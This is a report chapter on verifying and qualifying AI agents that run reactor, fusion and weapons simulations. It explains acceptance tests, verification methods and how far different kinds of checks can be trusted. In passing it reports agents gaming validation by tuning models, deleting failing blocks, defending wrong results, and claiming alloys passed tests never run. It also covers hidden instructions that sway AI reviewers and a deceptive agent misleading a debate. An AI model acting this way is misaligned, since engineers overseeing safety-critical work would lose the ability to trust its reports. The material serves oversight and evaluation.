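Suppose the engineers in the reactor study want an agent to work as an analyst, running the simulations at different pump speeds and reporting the casing's peak temperature. The numbers in this example are illustrative, and real ones would depend on the reactor.

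The engineers first define the task. The criteria apply only to one reactor design, one version of the simulation code, pump speeds from 40 to 100 per cent, and results at least 40 degrees below the safety limit. An engineer handles any result closer to the limit. The team then collects 60 cases it has already solved and checked, and keeps the answers where the agent can't read them. For 20 of these cases, it also has temperatures measured on a test rig.

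| Test | Condition for passing |
|---|---|
| Input decks | All 60 have the right geometry, materials, units and pump speed |
| Peak temperature | Within 5 degrees of the engineers' value in all 60 cases |
| Uncertainty | The agent's 90 per cent ranges contain the measured temperature in at least 16 of 20 cases, and no range is wider than 40 degrees |
| Repeat runs | Ten cases, run five times each, give temperatures within 2 degrees of each other |
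| Planted faults | In 20 extra cases with a deliberate fault, such as a conductivity in the wrong units, the agent reports the fault every time |
| Report | Every temperature in the report matches the output of a job in the supercomputer's own log |

The width of the ranges is limited because an agent could otherwise pass by giving enormous ones. The ranges should be right 90 per cent of the time, but the target is only 16 out of 20 because small samples vary a lot. Even an agent with perfectly calibrated ranges would miss this target about 4 per cent of the time. If an agent fails, the engineers need to find out whether the fault lies in the agent or in the simulation code. The last test would have caught the optimisation curve that URSA invented.

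The number of cases determines how much a perfect score proves. If an agent made silent errors in 5 per cent of cases, it would have a 4.6 per cent chance of completing 60 cases without one (0.95⁶⁰). A clean result is therefore good evidence that the true rate is below 5 per cent, provided the cases are independent and resemble the real work. But a rate just under 5 per cent could mean two or three wrong runs in a study of fifty. To show that the rate is below 1 per cent, the engineers would need about 300 clean cases. Catching all 20 planted faults is weaker evidence, because an agent that misses 14 per cent of such faults has about a 5 per cent chance of doing so.

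These tests correspond to the simulator trials. For the hardware stage, the agent would complete several whole studies on the real supercomputer, where jobs wait in queues and sometimes fail partway through. It would then spend three months in shadow mode, repeating studies that engineers were doing anyway. The engineers wouldn't see its answers until they had finished their own, so its answers couldn't influence theirs.

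To pass shadow mode, the agent would have to reach the same conclusion about safety as the engineers in every study. If its temperature differed from theirs by more than 5 degrees, a third engineer would investigate, because the error could be the engineers'. Experts who set physics problems for GPT-6 Astra found errors in their own solutions when they rechecked them.

An agent that passed could do the routine studies. If it later failed, the engineers would demote it to drafting input decks for them to check line by line. They would requalify it after a new model version, an edit to its instructions, an update to the simulation code or a wider range of pump speeds. They could rerun the 60 cases overnight, but shadow mode would take another three months. The National Academies' scheme makes no exception for minor updates, though a laboratory might be tempted to skip repeating shadow mode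 after one.

Passing these tests wouldn't justify letting the agent choose what to study, because none of them measures whether it would notice that a blocked channel is more dangerous than a slow pump.

### What no rule yet requires

Almost nothing in the worked example is mandatory. Order 414.1F requires acceptance criteria for the items and processes that a laboratory specifies, but a laboratory could decide that a research agent isn't one of them. Order 414.1F, the executive order and OMB's memoranda don't require a laboratory to run a research agent in shadow mode or to requalify it when a company updates the model. A laboratory also doesn't have to measure how often its agents make silent errors, or report the results if it does measure them.

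Nor does any rule require an independent check, so a reviewer who satisfies the quality order could still repeat the agent's mistake.

The gap matters most for nuclear weapons. NNSA wants to use agents to help certify weapon components faster, but M-25-21 excludes national security systems and doesn't count contractor-run weapons laboratories as agencies. The quality order still applies, and NNSA may add stricter policies. But the order's requirement that someone else check the work has no provisions specific to an agent that can produce thousands of designs overnight.

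DOE could close much of the gap through its contracts with the laboratories. In 2025, the National Academies recommended that DOE set and enforce standard procedures for training, documenting and reproducing scientific foundation models. When DOE rewrote its quality order in August 2026, it added no requirements for AI and applied the mandatory rules to less software.

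## How can a simulation run by an agent be verified and validated?

Engineers have standard tests of whether a code solves its equations, how large its numerical errors are and how well its results match measurements. These tests still work when an agent runs the simulation, but they assume that the input deck describes the intended problem. In recent experiments, agents' input decks often did not.

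### Testing a code on a made-up problem

The coffee program was easy to check because the cooling equation has an exact solution. The equations for a reactor or a fusion capsule usually don't have one, so engineers often use the **method of manufactured solutions**. An engineer makes up a solution, works out which problem it would solve, gives the code that problem, and compares the code's answer with the made-up solution. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (2025) describes this as a common way to verify codes that solve differential equations.

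For example, take a heated rod that runs from x = −1 to x = 1, with both ends at temperature 0. In suitable units its steady temperature T obeys −T″ = s, where s is the heat supplied at each point and T″ is the second derivative of T. The engineer picks

T = 1 − 0.68x² − 0.32x⁴,

which is 1 in the middle of the rod and 0 at the ends. Differentiating twice gives s = 1.36 + 3.84x². No real heater has to produce this pattern. The engineer simply gives the code this s and sees whether it returns the chosen T.

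A standard program divides the rod into equal intervals and estimates T″ at each point from the temperatures on either side. The error should be proportional to the square of the grid spacing, so the program has a design **order of accuracy** of 2, and halving the spacing should cut the error to a quarter. With spacings of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the temperature in the middle comes out as 0.920, 0.980 and 0.995. The observed order is

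p = ln[(0.980 − 0.920)/(0.995 − 0.980)]/ln 2 = ln(0.060/0.015)/ln 2 = 2,

as designed.

Suppose an agent writes its own version of the program and makes a mistake at one end of the rod. On the same three grids, the program gives peaks of 0.920, 0.960 and 0.980. Nothing looks wrong, because every plot shows a smooth hump and the peak gets closer to 1 with each finer grid. But the observed order is ln(0.040/0.020)/ln 2 = 1, which means the program contains a mistake.

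The mistake also increases the computation needed. To reduce the error to 0.001, the agent's program needs a grid about nine times finer than the correct program does. In a three-dimensional simulation, that would be roughly 700 times as many cells.

The made-up solution has to exercise the part of the code that might be wrong. A rod at the same temperature everywhere would not test heat flow, because no heat flows. The engineer should also work out s separately from the agent. If the agent has left a term out of the equation and derives s from that same equation, the code will pass the test despite the missing term.

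*MOOSEnger* (2026) describes an agent for MOOSE, Idaho National Laboratory's open-source framework for simulating several kinds of physics together. Using a fairly small open model, the agent wrote input decks for ten manufactured problems. All ten decks represented the requested equations, but only eight ran to completion with acceptable accuracy. In one failure, the solver did not converge within 50 iterations. The test ran each problem on a single grid and compared the error with a fixed limit, so it couldn't measure the order of accuracy. With a limit of 0.05, the faulty rod program would pass such a test on its finest grid.

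### Estimating the error when nobody knows the answer

A code that passes these tests can still give a poor answer if the grid is too coarse for the real problem. **Solution verification** estimates the error this causes. Suppose the engineers in the reactor study calculate how much hotter the casing is than the coolant, in hundreds of degrees, and again get 0.920, 0.980 and 0.995 on three grids.

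At order 2, each halving of the spacing removes three quarters of the remaining error. The last step changed the answer by 0.015, so the error still left is about a third of that, or 0.005. In general, the estimate for an infinitely fine grid is

f ≈ f₁ + (f₁ − f₂)/(2ᵖ − 1),

where f₁ and f₂ are the results on the finest and next-finest grids. Here it is 0.995 + 0.015/3 = 1.000.

Because this extrapolation is approximate, engineers multiply the estimated error by a safety factor, usually 1.25 when they have three grids. That gives 1.25 × 0.005 = 0.00625, or about 0.6 per cent of the result on the finest grid.

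This calculation needs the observed order of accuracy. If the agent with the faulty program assumed order 2, it would report 0.980 ± 0.008, and the true value of 1.000 would be well outside the range. With the measured order of 1, the range is 0.980 ± 0.025, which includes the true value.

An agent can do all of this unaided, with little extra computing. In three dimensions, halving both the grid spacing and the time step takes about 16 times as much computing, so the two coarser runs add about 7 per cent to the computing time of the finest. The information could change a conclusion. In the MADA study of mixing fluids, the best design beat the best from a separate follow-up by only about 11 per cent, so an error of roughly that size could reverse their order.

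### Comparing the result with a measurement

Suppose the engineers now build a test rig and measure a temperature rise of 0.970, or 97 degrees. The simulation's best estimate is 1.000, so the gap is 0.030. Part of it could come from numerical error (0.006), from uncertain inputs such as the pump speed (0.010), or from the measurement (0.015). Each of these figures is a range that should contain the error about 95 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, they combine to

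√(0.006² + 0.010² + 0.015²) = 0.019.

The gap is larger than that, which points to an error in the model itself of between 0.011 and 0.049, or about 1 to 5 degrees. An agent has to state what kind of uncertainty it is reporting. If the three figures were standard deviations instead, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in nine and would be weak evidence against the model.

A simulation with a model error can still be useful. An error of 5 degrees hardly matters if the casing stays 80 degrees below its safety limit, and here the simulation overestimates the temperature, which is safer than underestimating it. The same error could be unacceptable if the margin were 4 degrees.

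A real calculation shows how much numerical accuracy and physical accuracy can differ. *FUSION* (Lei, 2026) describes a plug-in that helps coding agents run nuclear-physics codes and, despite its name, is unrelated to fusion energy. Lei asked an agent to calculate how 50 MeV neutrons scatter off zirconium-90. When the agent halved the grid step and tightened two other numerical settings, the total reaction probability changed by about two parts in a million. Using exact instead of rounded particle masses changed it about 1,000 times as much. Two other solvers agreed almost perfectly with the result when given the same input.

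No measurement existed at 50 MeV, so the agent reported this and repeated the calculation at 24 and 55 MeV, where data were available. On average, the calculated values were 0.5 per cent below the measurements at 55 MeV but 7 per cent below at 24 MeV. Comparison with the other solvers couldn't have revealed these discrepancies because they used the same model of the nucleus.

One comparison can't show whether an agent's error ranges are generally the right width. For that, engineers need **calibrated coverage**, which means that ranges labelled 95 per cent contain the measured value about 95 per cent of the time. If an agent makes 100 predictions, about five measured values should fall outside their ranges. But if all five are among the ten cases at low pump speed, coverage there is only 50 per cent, even though overall coverage is 95 per cent. The National Academies' *Foundation Models for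 Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025) therefore recommends calibrating coverage on the conditions that DOE cares about.

A gap between simulation and measurement may also come from an error in handling the data. In *Best Practices for Scientific AI Workflows*, Britton, Cappello and colleagues discuss a Genesis project that combines simulations with data from several laboratories. They warn that a mismatch in units or processing can look like a disagreement with the physics. Their guide is a draft, and AI wrote large parts of it, but the warning is sensible. An agent that adjusts a correct model to close such a gap will make the model worse.

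### When the deck describes a different problem

None of these tests will reveal that an agent has accurately solved the wrong problem. Lei gives an example from FRESCO, a code for nuclear reactions. FRESCO normally calculates a radius from the mass numbers of both the projectile and the target, as r₀(Aₚ^(1/3) + Aₜ^(1/3)), but the model of the nucleus in Lei's study uses only the target's term. For a neutron and zirconium-90, FRESCO's formula gives 5.48r₀ instead of the correct 4.48r₀. A general-purpose assistant overlooked this difference and made every radius 22 per cent too large. The code still produced a smooth, plausible curve and gave no warning.

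In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents write decks like this. They had three models write MOOSE decks for 220 problems and let them use error messages to repair the decks. Each block in a MOOSE deck adds a known term to the equations, so a program can read the deck, reconstruct the equations and compare them with an expert's version. In 39 to 40 per cent of the 220 cases, the deck ran but differed substantially from what the prompt had asked for, which was about half of all the decks that ran.

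These figures need caution because Song and colleagues counted a deck as running once a solve started, so some of the wrong ones might have crashed later. Newer models have since replaced all three, but the problem isn't confined to old models. In *Beyond Executable Models* (2026), Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 attempted 38 hard tasks in Modelica, a language for modelling physical systems. On 21 of them, its model ran but didn't behave as the task required. The number fell to four when software kept track of the requirements.

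A high success rate may mean only that the runs finished. *PDE-Agents* (2026) reports that 97.8 per cent of 1,369 simulation runs succeeded, but the failures it lists are crashes, memory limits and similar faults. Studies that also test the results find much lower success rates.

| Study | Task | Ran or looked complete | Also passed a check of the physics or numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 220 MOOSE problems | 74–83% | 35–43% |
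| ChatCFD, as reported by Qu and colleagues | 315 fluid-flow cases | 82% | 68% |
| Qu and colleagues | 30 urban wind tasks, basic agent | 93% | 20% |

The last two rows come from Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result*. The last row shows a basic agent they used for comparison. It delivered complete files and records for 28 of 30 tasks, but only six tasks earned any credit for their numbers. With the same AI model inside their own framework, which checks the work as it goes, 17 did. A task without credit didn't necessarily have a wrong simulation. In one, the basic agent had solved all three cases but left some raw velocity data out of its list of evidence, so nobody could recalculate the result, which made it not much better than a wrong one for a laboratory's purposes.

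Agents do better when the method is well established and someone spells it out. *CompMat-Bench* (Zhang, Felix and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 94 steps from recent materials studies. With full instructions, the models passed between 62.8 and 97.9 per cent of the steps. The four agents analysed in most detail had the most trouble preparing input files, passing 37 to 77 per cent of those tasks. The best three of the four passed nearly all of the tasks that involved analysing output.

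*DREAMS* (2025) reports that its agent calculated the spacing of atoms in 27 crystals and came within about 1 per cent, on average, of the results of a human expert who used the same kind of quantum calculation. This shows that the agent can carry out the method correctly, but not how closely the method's results match real crystals.

### How the wrong physics gets in

An agent can state the physics correctly and still write the wrong input file. *OSWorld-Science* (2026) describes 20 runs in which a setting contradicted the task. Five diverged, which made the problem visible, and the other 15 converged to a different solution. In most of the 20, the agent's written reply gave the right physics but its input file did not match, so an engineer who read only the reply would have missed the error.

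One remedy is to have agents modify an input that already works. *Toward AI-Agent-Driven Particle Transport Simulations* (2026) recommends this for PHITS, a code that tracks radiation through matter, and Lei's plug-in works the same way. Starting from a working input prevents many mistakes, such as wrong conventions, but it can introduce others. *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (2026) found that agents sometimes copied every setting from a tutorial and missed conditions that the new request implied. An agent that starts from an input for a pump at full speed could easily keep a setting that is valid only if the water never boils.

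The equations can also be unsuitable for the conditions. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) follows a researcher with no background in fluid mechanics who used GPT and Claude models to simulate graphene growing in a furnace. The gas enters at 300 kelvin and heats to 1,273 kelvin, so its density falls to about a quarter of its inlet value. But the models used a transport equation that ignores changes in density, so up to 73 per cent of the methane seemed to disappear. The plot looked just like one in which methane was reacting at the surface, as the researcher expected.

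In the same study, an agent used a plausible argument about reaction and transport rates to defend a series of wrong results across three revisions of the model. An inlet velocity that should have been 3.45 metres per second remained at 14.6 for 13 prompts. Giving the AI models instructions drawn from the literature greatly reduced the number of prompts needed for the final stage, but it didn't eliminate either kind of error. This is a single case study with AI models from early 2026, so it shows how such errors happen but doesn't measure their frequency.

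Repairs are another source of errors. Song and colleagues found that models commonly clear an error message by deleting the block that caused it. If that block contains the term for change over time, the run will finish but calculate a steady state instead of an accident that develops over several minutes. *Reliability by Architecture* (2026) also lists removing a requested feature to avoid a failure as a common fault of simulation agents.

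An agent can also pass a validation test by tuning the model to fit, as in the coffee example. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that this problem is general because a test only approximates what people want, and enough optimisation against it will exploit the difference. To limit this, engineers can fix the permitted settings in advance, keep some measurements where the agent can't read them, and record how many versions it tried.

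Sometimes an agent has no outside measurement to check its simulation against. *EurekaBench* (2026), which tests AI scientists on subjects including fusion plasmas, reports that agents can invent test materials, assign properties to them and then evaluate their models on data based on those same choices. In one fusion task, GPT-6 Astra found that the balance of particles in the plasma determines only the ratio of two transport coefficients, so two wrong coefficients with the right ratio could match the measured density perfectly. *EurekaBench* lists this among the interesting observations that agents didn't explore further.

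### Checks that use the physics

Some physical laws hold whatever the details of the problem, so a short program can check them on every run. Energy is a good example. If a group of fuel rods produces 10 megawatts, and 60 kilograms of water flow past each second, the water should warm by about

10,000 kW/(60 kg/s × 5.5 kJ/kg·K) = 30 degrees.

If the simulation shows a temperature rise of 21 degrees, about 30 per cent of the heat is unaccounted for, and anyone can tell that something is wrong without taking a measurement.

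But this check would miss a mistake in the casing's conductivity. In a steady state, all of the heat reaches the water however well the metal conducts, so the energy balances even if the casing temperature is badly wrong. A check of units and plausible values can catch the mistake. The zirconium alloy in fuel rods conducts about 17 watts per metre-kelvin. If an agent types 17 into a code that takes conductivity in watts per centimetre-kelvin, the code will use 1,700 watts per metre-kelvin, over four times the conductivity of copper. A program can reject that value before the simulation starts.

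Another useful check is to switch off part of the physics. Chiang and He required the methane to be the same everywhere when there was no surface reaction. The faulty equation failed this test because methane still vanished with nothing to consume it. They set requirements like this before each stage of the work. For instance, the final model had to account for the methane entering and leaving to within 0.3 per cent.

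Checking a simulation while it runs can save computer time. In *Connecting AI Agents to Live Discrete Element Simulations* (2026), agents could inspect simulations of granular material during the run. Models including Claude Opus 5.5 reversed the sign of a stress or strain, and in some cases the agent noticed an impossible negative value and stopped the task early.

Agents don't always notice such signs. In one workflow that Zhang and colleagues studied, an intermediate step should have produced values of 25 to 28. In nine of the 15 failed runs, that step either gave values of 105 to 215 or didn't converge. Each time, the agent carried on despite the warning in its own output, and some final results were off by more than 100 per cent. An automatic limit on the intermediate value would have stopped many of these runs. But setting a limit requires knowing what a normal value is, which Zhang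 and colleagues suspect researchers learn mostly through practice and rarely write down.

No single check catches every error. *CFD Forge* (2026) recommends looking at several physical signals together, since the usual signs that a fluid simulation has finished don't establish that it is correct. Some errors may leave no trace in the output. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sets a time step of 3 femtoseconds instead of the requested 2. The simulation finishes and looks plausible, but its thermodynamics are wrong. A step of 1 femtosecond would only have wasted computer time. The simplest way to catch a wrong time step is to compare the script with the request.

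*A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026) reports a much larger benefit from automating traditional checks, including whether a problem has a stable solution and whether the numerical method converges. Silent failures fell from 42 to 1.5 per cent across 134 cases. On 72 problems from outside scientists, the success rate rose from 53 to 89 per cent. However, these results come from a single author at the company behind the system. The error estimates also depend on an AI model translating the scientist's request correctly, the step that went wrong in many of the other studies.

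### Surrogates outside their training range

A surrogate model needs a further check, because it has no equations to constrain its predictions outside the conditions it was trained on. Suppose a surrogate fits a straight line to y = x² using values of x between 1 and 2. The line y = 3x − 2.125 is never off by more than 0.125 in that range, so it will do well on held-back data from that range. But at x = 4, it gives about 9.9 instead of 16.

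It's harder to see when a surrogate has left its range if it has several inputs rather than one, because each value can be within its own range while the combination is unlike anything in the training data. Livermore trained the surrogate for its fusion capsules on about 3,000 simulations. Spread evenly over the five layer thicknesses, these would cover only about five values of each. If the thicknesses mostly rose and fell together in those simulations, a capsule with one thick layer and four thin ones would be far from any example.

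A program can look for signs that a surrogate is unreliable for a new design by measuring how far the design is from the nearest training examples, or by training several surrogates and checking whether they disagree. Neither method is foolproof. For example, surrogates trained on the same data can agree on a wrong answer. The National Academies recommend pairing such detection with a safe response. A fusion controller might hold its last good setting. A design study can simply run the full simulation whenever the surrogate is in doubt. The National Academies also warn that a model trained on one grid may fail on another, so changing the mesh can take a surrogate outside its range even if the capsule stays the same.

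### When full-scale tests are impossible

Validation is hardest where measurements are scarce. The National Academies cite microreactors, which have narrow safety margins and little data. They suggest combining experiments at facilities such as Idaho's Advanced Test Reactor with comparisons against trusted reference codes. They would also allow synthetic data from validated simulators where measurements are sparse, though such data contain any errors in the simulator.

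Nuclear weapons are the extreme case, because without full-scale tests the laboratories have to validate their codes in pieces. They measure how materials behave under great pressure and carry out subcritical experiments, which compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Lasers can reproduce some of the temperatures and densities of a nuclear explosion. The laboratories also have records from more than 1,000 past explosions.

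Each of these can test part of a simulation, but some errors may appear only when the parts act together. The size of an error can also change with scale, so a model that is wrong by 3 per cent in a small experiment may be wrong by 10 per cent in a full explosion. Ageing components and new designs also make a weapon less like the ones that were tested.

The old records are also weaker evidence if people have already adjusted a code to match them, and agents could make this worse. Suppose a wrong model has a 5 per cent chance of passing any one test by luck, and the laboratory requires it to pass three. The chance of passing all three is about one in 8,000. But if an agent tries 1,000 wrong versions overnight, and their results are independent, there is about a 12 per cent chance that at least one will pass. With 10,000 versions, the chance is about 71 per cent.

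A laboratory can get better evidence by recording the agent's prediction before a new subcritical experiment and allowing no changes afterwards. A correct prediction supports the part of the model that the experiment covers. The full explosion offers no new measurements to predict, so experts have to judge how far the evidence from smaller experiments and old tests extends.

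## Which checks deserve trust?

An agent's result can be checked with a test suite, a physics code or a second AI model, but passing each check shows something different. In their August 2026 survey of research agents, Ding and colleagues sort checks into eight tiers. A check ranks higher if passing it is better evidence that the claim is true, and if it is harder for an agent to get a wrong result past it.

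The table pairs each tier with a laboratory example. The formal proof example is hypothetical, and most placements are approximate because the survey mainly covers AI research.

| Tier | Check | Laboratory example | How a wrong result can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Formal proof, checked by a computer | A proof that the program reading the reactor study's input decks never crashes | The program correctly reads a deck with the wrong conductivity |
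| 2 | Tests that run the code | Oak Ridge tests the GPU kernels that AlphaEvolve writes | A kernel fails on an input that nobody tried |
| 3 | Simulator or physical measurement | Los Alamos runs URSA's capsule designs in Helios | The one-dimensional code can't show ripples that would ruin the capsule |
| 4 | Comparison with sources | Germany's Alfred Wegener Institute compares its agents' citations with the sources they retrieved | The dataset is real but comes from Greenland, not Antarctica |
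| 5 | Learned or indirect score | Livermore's surrogate scores MADA's capsules | The search finds a design that the surrogate overrates |
| 6 | Expert judgement | Livermore scientists approve MADA's follow-up studies | The agent's explanation is convincing but wrong |
| 7 | Agreement between agents, and similar weak signals | URSA's agents hold a symposium | All the agents share a mistaken belief |
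| 8 | A model's opinion of its own work | URSA reports that its alloys passed their tests | URSA never made the alloys |

The Greenland example comes from Kuznetsov and colleagues, who catalogued 28 incidents with their own agents. A user asked for an Antarctic ice core, and the top result was a Greenland one because the search matched the words "ice core" and ignored the hemisphere. The institute's source checks catch invented papers, which the agents also produced, but not a real source that answers a different question.

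The ranking is least convincing in the middle. Ding and colleagues rank expert judgement low because an agent can mislead a person, but an agent can also exploit a learned score. It may be harder to mislead an expert who asks to see the mesh than to exploit a surrogate that the agent has queried thousands of times.

A single study can also contain claims from several tiers. Helios checked the neutron yield of URSA's capsule, but if URSA explained why the layers worked so well, that explanation would be only the model's output, with no independent check. Ding and colleagues warn that a strong check on one claim can make neighboring claims look better supported than they are. In their example of agents that run telescopes, follow-up observations test an agent's choice of where to look, but usually nothing tests its interpretation of the light.

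Most language-model research agents rely heavily on tiers 4 to 8. Nine systems in the survey's sample could run a complete research loop, but physical experiments had validated the loop in only one, CAMEO, a materials system from 2020 that predates language-model agents.

Research can move very fast when a strong check is also quick to run. The degree–diameter problem asks for the largest network in which no point has more than a set number of links and no two points are more than a set number of steps apart. A computer can check a proposed network exactly, so nobody has to wait for an experiment to confirm a record. DeBardeleben counts 192 new records between January and 7 October 2026, in 80 of the 126 versions of the problem on a public list. Older reporting is incomplete, so the count doesn't prove that AI caused the surge.

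### What a proof about software covers

The coffee program shows how a proof differs from a test. At each time step of length h, the program subtracts kh(T − 20) from the temperature T. Each step therefore multiplies the gap between the coffee and the room by 1 − kh. If kh is no more than 1, this factor can't be negative, so hot coffee can never become colder than the room.

That short proof covers every starting temperature above 20 °C and every step up to 33 minutes, while the earlier tests covered only two step lengths. With a 40-minute step, the program would wrongly cool the coffee from 90 °C to 6 °C.

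But no proof about the program could have revealed that the real cup cools faster than the equation predicts.

Proofs about real software used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Claude started from existing fuzz tests, which try to crash a program by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. It turned these tests into mathematical statements about all inputs up to a certain size, then proved them.

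Smith (2026) reports 180 million lines of proofs in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. Nobody has to read them, because a separate program, Rocq, checks each one. The work also exposed bugs that ordinary testing had missed for years. The news site РБК-Украина reports in *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* that one of these bugs, in an image decoder, appears only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory.

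EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that programs exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. The proofs are limited to 239 entry points, to inputs under 64 megabytes, and to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They also cover only single-threaded programs, whereas a large physics simulation runs on many processors at once. For now, a laboratory would do better to try this kind of proof on small components, such as the program that reads input decks.

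A proof can also leave gaps in the software itself:

- **The specification.** Someone first has to state formally how the program should behave, as Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, points out. A proof checker can't tell whether that statement captures what the scientists wanted.
- **The surrounding software.** kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib. The test found a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the language used for the proof.
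- **The proof checker.** Lean has had bugs too. Programmers have written versions of its core in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Running a proof through two of them is a good example of an independent check.

Writing down the rule that a program should obey can help find bugs even without a formal proof. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports a test on 21 known bugs, each of which broke such a rule. When Claude Mythos 5 had to work out the rule from the code, it found 11 bugs by reviewing the code and 8 by trying to write informal proofs that the code was correct. When the researchers supplied the rule, it found 20 by review and all 21 by attempting informal proofs.

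Some recent models could recall most of the older bugs without seeing the code, so memory may have raised these scores. But memory probably doesn't explain why supplying the rule helped so much. Scientists at a laboratory know many such rules, such as that the heat leaving the fuel rods must equal the heat reaching the water. An agent checking a heat-flow code would probably find more errors if the scientists wrote those rules down for it.

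### How false accepts add up

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 alloys for the casing of the reactor's fuel rods, and only 100 of them would work. A simulation passes 95 per cent of the good alloys and 2 per cent of the 9,900 bad ones, so it accepts 95 good alloys and 198 bad ones. Only 32 per cent of the accepted alloys are good.

In general, the share of accepted results that are right is

πs/(πs + (1 − π)f),

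where π is the share of candidates that are right, s is the share of right ones that pass, and f is the share of wrong ones that pass.

The same check can therefore be good enough for one job and poor for another. If half the alloys were good to begin with, 98 per cent of those accepted would be good. Routine work, in which an agent repeats a study it usually gets right, is closer to this case. In a search for something rare, a much larger share of the accepted results are wrong.

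Faster agents can make this worse. If the agent proposed 100,000 alloys but still only 100 were good, the simulation would accept 95 good alloys and 1,998 bad ones, and the share of accepted alloys that were good would fall to under 5 per cent.

Suppose the laboratory takes the 293 alloys accepted from the original 10,000 and tests them for corrosion in a furnace, and the furnace test has the same pass rates as the simulation. If its mistakes are independent of the simulation's, it will pass about 90 of the good alloys and four of the bad ones. About 96 per cent of the alloys accepted will then be good, but the furnace test will have rejected another five good ones.

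But suppose the laboratory instead uses another simulation with the same faulty corrosion data. That simulation could also pass all 293 alloys. Every alloy would have passed two checks, but still only 32 per cent would be good.

Before any check, the odds that an alloy is good are 1 to 99. Passing the simulation multiplies these odds by 0.95/0.02, or 47.5, and passing an independent furnace test multiplies them by 47.5 again. Passing a check that repeats the simulation's errors leaves the odds unchanged.

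Many real pairs of checks will fall in between. If the furnace test passed 30 per cent of the bad alloys that the simulation had accepted, about 60 per cent of the final list would be good.

A laboratory can measure this overlap by taking wrong results that have passed one check and counting how many also pass the other. If the simulation passes 2 per cent of wrong results, the laboratory would have to plant about 5,000 faults to get 100 to try on the other check. An agent could plant that many with little effort, but planted faults may be easier to catch than the mistakes agents make naturally.

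It usually makes sense to run the faster check first. At the speeds in Livermore's copper-plate study, a surrogate could screen 10,000 designs in under two minutes. If 293 passed, running MARBL for half an hour on each would take about 147 hours, compared with 5,000 hours for all 10,000.

GridAI, a Genesis project on the electricity grid, works this way. Its surrogate ranks possible emergencies, such as power lines failing in a hurricane. A physics-based model then solves each selected case again from the start, so the final risk estimates don't contain the surrogate's errors, according to Britton and colleagues. This protects against a harmless case that the surrogate ranks too high, but a dangerous case that it ranks too low may never reach the physics-based model. The team could look for such cases by also solving a random sample of those the surrogate rejected.

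How much checking is worthwhile depends on how much harm wrongly accepting a result would do, compared with the harm from delay. Britton and colleagues warn that fast checks, such as whether code compiles or a file has the right format, can create false confidence if people treat them as evidence that the science is right. Such checks may be enough for an exploratory plot, but not for a casing alloy that is about to go into a reactor.

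### When several models agree

Agreement between AI models is evidence only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose three models review an agent's results, and each misses 10 per cent of the wrong ones. If their misses are independent, all three will miss only one wrong result in 1,000. But if half of each model's misses come from a mistaken belief that all three share, all three will miss the same wrong results at least 50 times in 1,000. Adding a fourth model with the same belief won't bring that figure below 50.

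If the literature contains a wrong melting point, several models that learned from it may repeat the error. Using models from different companies can help, but Ding and colleagues point out that the benefit shrinks as the models become more alike. DeBardeleben recommends independent data, different methods and physical tests as stronger checks.

Shared mistakes can also affect a whole research programme. Forty projects may each look reasonable even though they all depend on the same wrong assumption. DeBardeleben suggests reserving some capacity for experiments that could prove such assumptions wrong.

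### AI judges

An AI judge is a model that scores another model's work. Ding and colleagues cite studies in which strong judges agreed with human preferences about 80 per cent of the time. That may sound high, but if a check passed 80 per cent of the good alloys and 20 per cent of the bad ones, it would accept 80 good alloys and 1,980 bad ones. Only about 4 per cent of the accepted alloys would be good. (This is only an illustration, because agreeing with people's preferences is different from recognising a correct scientific result.)

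The scores of language-model judges can also be biased by an answer's length or its position in a list, and these judges tend to favour text they identify as their own. This preference is a particular problem for research agents. A language model learns to write text to which it assigns high probability, and as a judge it gives such text higher scores. An agent that keeps revising a report to raise its score from a judge in the same model family can therefore succeed without improving the science.

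Some audits found that AI reviewers rewarded confident overclaiming and penalised statements about risks. A reactor report that described its uncertainty could therefore score lower than one that left it out. Repeating the review wouldn't necessarily reveal this bias, since a biased reviewer can still be very consistent. The agent's report can also contain hidden instructions that change the reviewer's verdict.

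Model judges are more useful when a mistake does little harm, such as when a laboratory is deciding which of 1,000 ideas to simulate first, but even then they need testing. DeBardeleben cites a benchmark on ranking hypotheses in which a score based on a model's confidence did better than asking a model to judge, though the score was still far from reliable.

A judge may do better if it can also read the agent's reasoning, but visible reasoning is becoming a weaker basis for oversight, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

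### Debates between agents

In a debate, several models answer a question, criticise each other's answers and try to reach agreement. Research has found that such groups tend to be more accurate than a single model. *When collaboration fails* (Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when one member tries to mislead the others with confident, coherent arguments.

That one agent lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 per cent and increased agreement on wrong answers by more than 30 per cent. Adding more agents or more rounds of debate didn't reliably help. Retrieving documents to support the arguments could make the problem worse, because even poor documents made flawed arguments seem more credible.

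Most laboratories won't have a deceptive agent, so these figures probably overstate the everyday risk. But an agent can be persuasive and wrong without being deceptive. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three models discussed photographs of crops, and none had instructions to deceive. Grok-4.20 changed its own answer in only 1.3 per cent of cases and was among the least accurate, yet Qwen-VL cited Grok's reasoning 324 times when changing its answer.

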